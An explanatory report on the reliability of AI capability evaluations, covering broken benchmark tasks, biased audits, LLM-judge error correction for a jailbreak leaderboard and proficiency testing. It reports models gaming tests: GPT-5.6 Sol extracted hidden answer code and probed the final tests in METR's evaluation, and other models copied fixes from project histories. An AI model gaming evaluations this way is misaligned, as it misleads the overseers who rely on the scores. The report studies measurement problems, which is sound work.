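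OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation within five months. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. After AI agents that could run the code examined these tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

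Most of the listed fault categories lower scores, including overly strict tests, instructions that omit requirements and instructions that mislead. Tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers named this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A laboratory that relied on the agents alone would have underestimated how common these faults are, and they make models look more capable.

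The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on tasks that the agents had judged broken. The tests may have let some incomplete solutions through, and the model may have copied other solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

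Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built an agent to read the transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a drop of 14 points, although retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score. If blocking retrieval didn't affect its other passes, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor needed the rerun to measure the effect on the score, because the transcripts showed only how the model had passed.

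Closing a shortcut can also make a test less realistic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a model searching for a known security flaw. If the model has seen the flaw in training or can look it up, the test measures its ability to exploit known flaws rather than find new ones. But a model without internet access no longer resembles a real attacker, who would have it. The laboratory has to determine which of these abilities matters for its decision.

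FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program checks. According to a chronology on systems-analysis.ru, the first 300 problems were completed in February 2025 and the 50 hardest, called Tier 4, in June 2025. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark, six times its original estimate.

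A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because a correct solution doesn't match it. For example, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that faults in two problems had denied credit to several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the audit's corrections raised scores across models and left their ranking much the same. Someone choosing the best model could therefore have used the uncorrected version without much harm. But the errors could mislead a laboratory that compares scores with a fixed threshold, because an error that affects all models equally can still put every model on the wrong side of it.

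FrontierMath also allows a simple check for leaks. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but Epoch holds others back. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the held-back Tier 4 problems and 18% of the others, so Epoch found no evidence that access had helped it. The held-back problems may have been easier, but if access had helped a lot, the model would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

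### How the choice of tasks affects an audit

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified applies to the 138 problems that o3 often failed. A problem with overly strict tests is likely to end up in that group, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. Even if none of those were faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, so OpenAI's audit sets a minimum but doesn't show how much higher the true rate is.

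Auditing only the questions that models got wrong also misses faults that let wrong answers pass. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that collected every question that at least one of the strongest models got wrong, and acknowledges that this can't detect defects in questions that all the models answered correctly. For example, if an answer key contains a common misconception, every model may give the same wrong answer and be marked correct.

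Removing faulty questions can bias the corrected score upwards if the auditor reviews only the questions the model failed. Suppose that 20 questions are ambiguous and a model picks the intended reading for half of them. The auditor will remove the ten it got wrong and leave in the ten it got right by luck. For four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. On one of these four, the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the set shrank from 202 questions to 116. If the model had scored zero on the 86 missing questions, leaving them out would have raised its score to about 82%.

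Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures didn't determine which questions the physicists reviewed, gained 24 points on the same set, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 31. That difference fits the bias, although GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be better at physics. The physicists' results on the CritPt benchmark are less open to this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the benchmark's 70 problems before Ansari and colleagues changed any questions, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. They derived their own answer key because they didn't have access to the official one, and they attribute most of the gap to differences in grading.

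A laboratory can avoid the bias by also auditing a random sample of unflagged tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's filter did not flag 445 tasks, and the published figures don't include a deeper review of any of them. If engineers checked 30 of these at random and found no faults, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the 445, or some 45 tasks, were broken. If a benchmark had never been audited and 10 of 50 randomly chosen tasks were faulty, the laboratory could say with the same confidence that the true rate was between 10% and 34%.

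AI agents are making it cheaper to check every task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an agent to audit 168 benchmarks and reported critical problems in over 25.7% of the tasks. Leaving out the problem tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. But an auditing agent's own error rates are unknown. Before relying on one, a laboratory would need human reviewers to check some of the tasks the agent cleared and some it flagged, as they would when checking a judge.

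A laboratory that wants to rely on a negative result should still read the failures first, because the errors that could lead it to release a dangerous model are among them. But it shouldn't present the corrected score as an unbiased measurement.

### When the result depends on how to score cheating

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The result of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) depended on a scoring decision. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions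 to reveal what the final tests would check.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours.

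More runs of the same evaluation would narrow the interval in the first row, but they wouldn't show which row to use. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have solved it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives a low estimate of its honest ability, and counting every one as a success gives a high estimate. A company with a policy of restricting any model with a horizon above 50 hours would release GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule and restrict it under the other two.

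Before paying for more runs, the company should decide what it wants to measure. If it is worried about an AI that gets its way by any means available, finding and exploiting a bug is part of the capability. If it wants to know whether the model can do long software projects, cheating attempts are closer to missing data. Discarding these attempts left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks, and repeats would help only if the model stopped cheating on those tasks. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so new runs would be more useful if the evaluator first fixed the exploitable bugs and stated the rules more clearly.

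Without settling the question, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Comparing scores with outcomes outside the test

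An audit can confirm that a test measures what its designers intended, but not that its scores predict anything outside the test. To check whether they do, evaluators have to measure the real outcome, which is usually the most expensive kind of validation.

Software is one of the cheaper fields for checking benchmark scores against real outcomes, because the people who decide whether to accept real code changes can review a model's work directly. In METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

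METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. These served as a control, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Without this control, METR would have attributed every rejection to the quality of the AI's work. After adjusting for it, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores implied, and that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others were correct but badly written. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), a comparison on 18 real tasks, similarly found that agents often wrote working code that a project couldn't use without further changes.

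The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automated checks. Without further elicitation, a SWE-bench Verified score was too optimistic for a laboratory deciding whether a model could replace programmers. Many of the rejections for style wouldn't matter to a laboratory that only wanted to know whether the model could fix a bug.

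METR also looked for correct changes that the benchmark had wrongly failed, and found them in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose faults could make a correct solution fail, and audited only problems that a strong model kept failing. METR examined particular failed attempts, most of which may have been wrong whatever the tests required. Its sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

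In biology, the outcome that matters is what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's help. AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, raising the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomized trial. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block such questions.

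Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

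A high score on a written biology test is therefore weak evidence that a model would greatly help a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that participants may not have gotten the models' best answers, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A low score may be more informative, since a model that can't solve a laboratory problem in writing is unlikely to help much in the laboratory. The trial couldn't test this because it used models chosen for their high scores.

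The trial itself had limited sensitivity. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Assuming the usual 5% false positive rate, the negative result is 64/95 as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, gives about 22%. The result also applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

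Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay comes to about $450,000, roughly the cost of 48 PaperBench evaluations. Staff, equipment and materials would add to that. A single laboratory would struggle to justify this expense for one release decision, but several developers that rely on the same written tests could reasonably share it. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, had representatives on its advisory board.

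A trial like this can get more information from each participant by recording how far they progress, not just whether they finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group completed 21 of them at a higher rate. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. They also recommend larger pilot studies to measure how often people succeed without help, because low success rates removed most of the trial's statistical power.

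## Splitting a budget between human-checked labels and more graded runs

Most laboratories can't afford to measure real outcomes often, but nearly all can afford to have people check an automated judge. The judge can grade thousands of outputs for the price of a few hundred human labels, so the laboratory has to decide how many of each to buy. This version of the choice between testing and checking has an exact answer, because the labels measure the judge's error rates and statisticians have known since 1970 how to divide the money.

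### Correcting the judge's count

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how well leading models' safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model help with something it would normally refuse. The requests were about weapons and cyberattacks. The first round of tests alone produced 240,000 responses, too many to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to score each response on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores were high enough.

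To check the judge, five members of the team labelled 600 responses by hand and found 246 successful jailbreaks. The judge had missed 58 of these, giving it a sensitivity of 76.4%, and had wrongly flagged 8 of the other 354 responses, giving it a specificity of 97.7%.

With these two rates, evaluators can correct the judge's count. The judge's flags are a mixture of jailbreaks it caught and other responses it flagged by mistake:

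observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the leaderboard's judge flags 20% of a new batch of responses, the corrected rate is 0.177 / 0.741, or 23.9%. This figure is only an illustration, because for two of the four models, Timm and colleagues chose which responses to label partly by the judge's verdict, and a random sample would have given a different miss rate.

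Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. With the leaderboard's error rates, false alarms and misses cancel when 8.7% of responses are jailbreaks. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, so the judge's count is too high.

The judge's misses matter for the leaderboard's main result, the number of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the judge finds that it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as biology. If the judge missed 23.6% of every technique's successes, a technique would have to work 98% of the time to reach that bar on average. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so at that rate even a technique that always worked would average only 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the judge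 counted ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. But some techniques that work more than 75% of the time have probably gone uncounted. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they report, but argue that this doesn't change how the models compare.

### Why grading more outputs stops helping

The corrected rate c combines three estimates, each with its own random error: the observed rate r among n graded outputs, the sensitivity s measured on *a* labelled jailbreaks, and the specificity q measured on b other labelled responses.

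The next step is to see how far an error in each estimate moves the result. An error of one point in r moves the corrected rate by 1/(s + q − 1) points, which is 1.35 in the example. An error of one point in q moves it by (1 − c)/(s + q − 1), or 1.03 points, and an error of one point in s moves it by c/(s + q − 1), or 0.32 points. The variance (the square of the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error) of a measured share such as r is r(1 − r)/n. Independent errors add up as squares, so:

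variance of c ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + c² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − c)² × q(1 − q)/b] / (s + q − 1)²

Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only with more labels. For an observed rate of 20% and the leaderboard's 600 labels, the formula gives a variance of 0.291/n + 0.000076 + 0.000066. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.1 points with 1,000 graded outputs and 1.3 points with 10,000, and it never falls below 1.2 points. Past about 2,000 graded outputs, the limited number of labels is the larger source of error.

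Suppose the laboratory already has 10,000 graded outputs. Grading another 90,000 would lower the standard error from 1.3 points to 1.2. Doubling the number of labels to 1,200 would lower it to 1.0.

With 10,000 outputs, an evaluator who ignores the judge's errors would report a standard error of 0.4 points around an estimate that is 3.9 points too low. Lee and colleagues simulated this mistake with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. For most true rates, the 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

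Corrected intervals can be wide, however. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the human votes to calibrate the judge, then estimated how often each of six models wins. The corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### The square-root rule

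With a fixed budget, the question becomes how many outputs to grade for each label. Write the variance as A/n + B/m, where n is the number of graded outputs and m the total number of labels. In the example A is 0.291 and B is 0.085. Minimising this sum for a given amount of money leads to the rule

graded outputs per label = √(A/B × price of a label / price of a graded output)

If a label costs 20 times as much as a graded output, the rule gives √(3.42 × 20), or about 8 graded outputs per label, and the laboratory would spend 71% of the budget on labels. The ratio changes slowly with the price because of the square root. If a label cost 80 times as much as a graded output, the ratio would rise only to about 17, and labels would take up 83% of the budget.

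A and B depend on the judge's error rates, which the laboratory doesn't know until it has some labels. It can first estimate the ratio from a small pilot. A rough estimate is enough, because using half or twice the rule's ratio of graded outputs to labels raises the standard error by only about 5%.

The rule goes back to the statistician Aaron Tenenbein, who analysed a method called double sampling in 1970. A cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample, and an exact but expensive one classifies a random part of it. Evaluators then find what share of the flagged outputs are really positive, and what share of the unflagged ones, and weight the two shares by how often the cheap method flags an output in the large sample. If K is the squared correlation between the cheap verdict and the true one, the variance is

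true rate × (1 − true rate) × [(1 − K)/m + K/n]

K is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When K is 1, only the number of graded outputs matters. For the leaderboard's judge, K is about 0.63, and the best ratio is 5.8 graded outputs per label.

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, works on the same principle and also handles ratings that aren't a simple yes or no. It takes the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the labelled ones. The result is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the share of outputs that people should label:

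share to label = √(price of a judgement / price of a label × E / (V − E))

E is the judge's average squared error and V is the variance of the human ratings. If E is too close to V, the judge isn't worth using and people should rate everything. When a human label costs 20 times as much as a judge rating, the cutoff is about 95% of V. The leaderboard's judge has an E of about 40% of V, so at that price people should label 18% of the outputs.

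*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, by Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), extends the method to estimates for one kind of case instead of an average over all cases. The variance again has one term that falls with more labels and one that falls with more predictions, and Sui and colleagues also derive the best split of a budget between the two. These estimates need more labels, because labels on dissimilar cases contribute little.

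The table below shows what a lab could get for $3,000 if a label cost $2, a graded output cost 10 cents, and the true jailbreak rate were 23.9%.

| How the money is spent | Labels | Graded outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no correction | 0 | 30,000 | 0.2 points, but 3.9 points too low |
| Corrected rate, 600 labels | 600 | 18,000 | 1.26 points |
| People alone | 1,500 | 0 | 1.10 points |
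| Corrected rate, square-root rule | 1,061 | 8,774 | 1.06 points |
| Double sampling, square-root rule | 1,164 | 6,727 | 0.87 points |

With the leaderboard's mix of labels, 41% of them jailbreaks, the corrected rate barely improves on people working without a judge. If the labels were a random sample, only 24% would be jailbreaks and the corrected rate would have a standard error of 1.16 points, worse than people alone. The formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. A random sample of labels is also direct evidence about the rate, and double sampling uses it for both purposes.

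Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge beats human labeling of the same number of outputs, assuming that graded outputs are free and unlimited. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

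All of this assumes that outputs are cheap to produce, but running a long agent task can cost far more than paying a person to label the result. If it costs ten times as much, then under the rule for the leaderboard's judge, people should label every output.

### Which outputs people should label

The laboratory can get more from the same number of labels by choosing them well. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels should go to each kind of response. In terms of the leaderboard, their approximate rule is

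other responses / jailbreaks = (1/observed rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

With an observed rate of 20%, this comes to 1.24, so 332 of the 600 labels should be on other responses and 268 on jailbreaks. That is close to the actual split of 354 and 246, and switching to it would lower the standard error by less than 0.01 points. The split matters more for rare behaviour, because the judge then has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a jailbreak. If the judge flags only 5% of responses, the rule puts 85% of the labels on responses that aren't jailbreaks, and the standard error falls from 1.1 points with an even split to 0.9.

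Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, estimating the error rates from those, and then using the rule to divide the rest of the budget. This is hard in practice because people find out whether a response is a jailbreak only by labelling it. If 24% of responses are jailbreaks, finding each one in a random sample takes about four labels. The rule is easiest to apply if the laboratory already has responses of known type, for instance from an earlier evaluation.

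Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing outputs according to how likely the judge is to be wrong about them, which can be estimated beforehand. The best policy is to send each output to a person with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and to send the most doubtful outputs every time. To keep the estimate unbiased, evaluators then divide each correction by that output's probability of selection, so a correction to an output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times.

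The leaderboard's labels give an example. Among the labelled responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge had flagged 194 as jailbreaks, and six of those (3%) were not. It had not flagged 206, and 58 of those (28%) were jailbreaks. The judge was therefore about nine times as likely to be wrong about an unflagged response from these models, so an unflagged response should be three times as likely to go to a person. Timm and colleagues labelled roughly equal numbers of each. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, none of the 198 unflagged responses was a jailbreak, so few labels are needed there. Each unflagged response should still have some chance of being checked, because otherwise nobody would notice if the judge began to miss jailbreaks.

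In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. Combining a cheap rater with an expensive one took about 40% of the budget needed to reach the same typical error, 5 percentage points, with the expensive rater alone. However, both raters were models, and human labels may be harder to predict. The expensive rater was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts.

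Most of the saving came from combining the judge's ratings with human ones, and targeting the doubtful outputs for human labelling often added little. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, targeting was only slightly better than random selection, because the judge's stated confidence did not predict its errors well. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that having people label a fixed share of outputs at random was still clearly better than using human labels alone. A laboratory without good estimates of the judge's uncertainty can start with random selection.

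### More outputs or more raters

A laboratory can also spend its labelling budget on second opinions. For estimating an average, this is usually a poor use of the money. Suppose that N outputs each get K ratings. The variance of the average is

(variance between outputs)/N + (variance between raters)/(N × K)

If the total number of ratings, N × K, is fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when every rating goes to a different output. Second opinions become worthwhile only when outputs are expensive. The best number of raters is then another square root:

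K = √(price of an output / price of a rating × variance between raters / variance between outputs)

If the variance between raters is a quarter of the variance between outputs, two ratings per output are best when an output costs 16 times as much as a rating.

The answer is different when people's disagreement is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, as with whether a comment is offensive. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated such ratings based on five real sets of labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. In each simulation, one model gave answers with the same spread as the human raters and another gave slightly distorted answers. The researchers checked how many ratings it took to tell the models apart. For every set of labels, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings. The design that needed the fewest ratings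 nearly always had more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual three to five.

The value of extra raters per item depends on the scoring method. If evaluators reduce each item's ratings to the most popular answer, extra raters add little once that answer is clear, but if they compare the full spread of answers, each extra rater makes the comparison more precise. A laboratory that asks whether an exploit worked needs many outputs with one careful check each, while one that asks whether a reply would offend people needs many opinions on each reply.

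Adding more judges also uses up human labels. A panel of seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, so 600 labels would average fewer than five per combination. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared two ways of using a seven-judge panel in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. One learns the right answer separately for every combination of verdicts, and the other combines the verdicts with a simple formula that has few numbers to estimate. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Learning every combination did better in controlled tests where the judges' verdicts mattered jointly and there were enough labels to cover the combinations. A laboratory with a few hundred labels should therefore use few judges or combine them simply.

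### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the labelled outputs as on the rest, but the way the laboratory chooses outputs to label can break this assumption. Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 97% of the flagged ones and 28% of the unflagged ones were jailbreaks. If the judge had flagged 20% of all the models' responses, the unflagged ones, where all the misses are, would be heavily underrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 28%, so about 42% of the responses would be jailbreaks, compared with the 24% from the simple correction. The judge would have missed 54% of those jailbreaks. Evaluators can still use the labels if they record how likely each response was to be selected and weight it accordingly.

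Double sampling and prediction-powered methods can also fail when the labels come from a set with a different true rate. The corrected rate remains valid in that case, which is its main advantage over them. For example, the simulated judge of Lee and colleagues has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 25% of the labelled outputs are correct but 50% of the outputs under test are, the judge passes 45% of the labelled outputs and so appears to overstate the rate by 20 points. It passes 60% of the test outputs, so the prediction-powered estimate is 40%, ten points too low. The corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. A laboratory should use a prediction-powered method if it draws its labels at random from the outputs it is testing, and the corrected rate if it reuses old labels.

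Neither method helps if the judge's error rates are different on the new outputs. The leaderboard's judge missed 33% of biology jailbreaks but 11% of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It raised no false alarms among the labelled responses in either field, so an observed jailbreak rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 30% in biology and 23% in cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then combining the results, but this leaves fewer labels for each group. The biology miss rate is estimated from only 60 jailbreaks and could plausibly be from 23% to 46%.

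New models raise the same problem. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) argues that evaluators need fresh labels each time a system changes, because a new style of output may alter the judge's errors. The argument is plausible, but Lonkar tests it only in a simulation. On the leaderboard, three of the four models in the main ranking are newer than the versions whose responses people labelled. The judge's miss rates on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar (23.0% and 24.7%), which is somewhat reassuring. Its miss rates on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are unknown because the labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of either.

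People make mistakes, but the formula treats their labels as the truth. Suppose that a judge is perfect, that 24% of responses are jailbreaks, and that the person labelling them is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. The judge will appear to miss 14% of jailbreaks, and the correction will raise its accurate count of 24% to 26.6%, which is the rate the person would have reported. If three people label each response independently and the majority decides, the corrected rate is 24.4%. This is a good reason to have several people label each response in the calibration set, even when that would be wasteful elsewhere. Extra raters don't help if they have all misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

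Timm and colleagues had two people independently label a fifth of the responses, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Reviewers then relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. That lowered the judge's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%, and would lower the corrected rate in the example from 24.9% to 23.9%. This one-point change is almost as large as the standard error, and nearly all of it comes from human labelling errors. The review covered only disagreements, so it could only improve the judge's apparent accuracy, and cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake stayed in the data. Relabelling a random sample of the 516 agreements would have shown how common those cases were.

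Finally, the correction breaks down when the judge is little better than chance. It divides the variance by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which multiplies the variance by 1.6 if the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, by 25 at 60%, and by 100 at 55%. Lee and colleagues also show that the correction needs only about 3 labels to reliably reduce the bias of the judge's raw score when both rates are 90%, but about 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%. At exactly 50%, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

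When a behaviour is rare, correcting for the judge's errors can give an impossible answer, even if the judge is good. If the leaderboard's judge flagged 1% of responses, which is below its false positive rate of 2.3%, the corrected rate would be −1.7%. Evaluators would report zero, with an interval whose upper end depends mostly on how precisely they know the false positive rate. For a behaviour that rare, it is often cheaper to have people read every response the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

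## Comparing evaluators on the same model

A laboratory that has audited its tasks and calibrated its judge can still make a mistake that comes from its own habits, such as a setting nobody remembers choosing. Other evaluators probably have different habits, so if they test the same model and get a different result, the laboratory knows there is a discrepancy to explain. Chemical, medical and forensic laboratories routinely make such comparisons, but AI evaluators have made only a few.

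### How a proficiency test works

In a proficiency test, an organiser prepares a batch of identical samples, such as bottles of water containing dissolved lead, and sends one to each laboratory. The laboratories measure their samples by their usual methods and report the results, which the organiser scores. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisers, requires them, among other things, to check that the samples are alike and don't change in transit. Accredited laboratories generally have to take part in such tests where suitable ones exist.

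The usual score is

z = (reported result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best figure for the truth. The standard deviation is the size of error that the organiser considers normal for a competent laboratory. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning. If the assigned value is 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5:

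- Laboratory A reports 10.4, so z = 0.8, which is satisfactory.
- Laboratory B reports 11.7, so z = 3.4, and it has to look for the cause.

An organiser who dissolved a known amount of lead in the water knows the right answer. Otherwise, the organiser can ask a reference laboratory or use the participants' consensus, which may be wrong. Suppose the water contains 12.0 micrograms, but most laboratories use a method that loses a sixth of the lead. The consensus will be about 10.0, and a laboratory that correctly reports 12.0 will get a z-score of 4.

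### What fingerprint examiners' tests can establish

A proficiency test shows whether a laboratory applies a method as well as its peers do, but not necessarily how often the method itself is wrong. Forensic examiners took proficiency tests for years before anyone had properly measured the error rates of many of their methods. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* that courts shouldn't rely on a method for matching fingerprints, bullets or bite marks until studies had measured its error rates. For methods that depend on human judgement, it wanted studies in which many examiners judge many samples whose true origin the researchers know. It concluded that crime-scene fingerprint analysis met this standard and that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting it.

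*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), the larger of the two main fingerprint studies, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners missed 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of them missed at least one. False matches were much rarer, with five examiners making six in total. The council left out inconclusive comparisons and counted six false matches in 3,628, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In the other study, by the Miami-Dade police, the rate could be as high as 1 in 18, although some of the errors may have been clerical.

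Ulery and colleagues also found that a second examiner, working independently, would have caught all the false matches and most of the misses. This suggests that the false matches were mistakes by individual examiners, the kind of error that comparing evaluators catches.

Comparing examiners works less well when they aren't independent. In 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners agreed, and so did an expert appointed by the court. Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and the FBI withdrew its identification. Each person who checked the match knew that another examiner had already made it.

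Routine proficiency tests may also be too easy. The council noted that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, the leading American supplier, had publicly said that the forensic community favours easy tests. Laboratories prefer to pass, and suppliers depend on laboratories as customers. A perfect score on easy samples is weak evidence of how well an examiner handles smudged or partial prints. Examiners also usually know when they are being tested and may take more care than they do in casework. The council wanted organisers to mix test samples into ordinary casework so that examiners couldn't tell them apart.

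### Three joint exercises by government institutes

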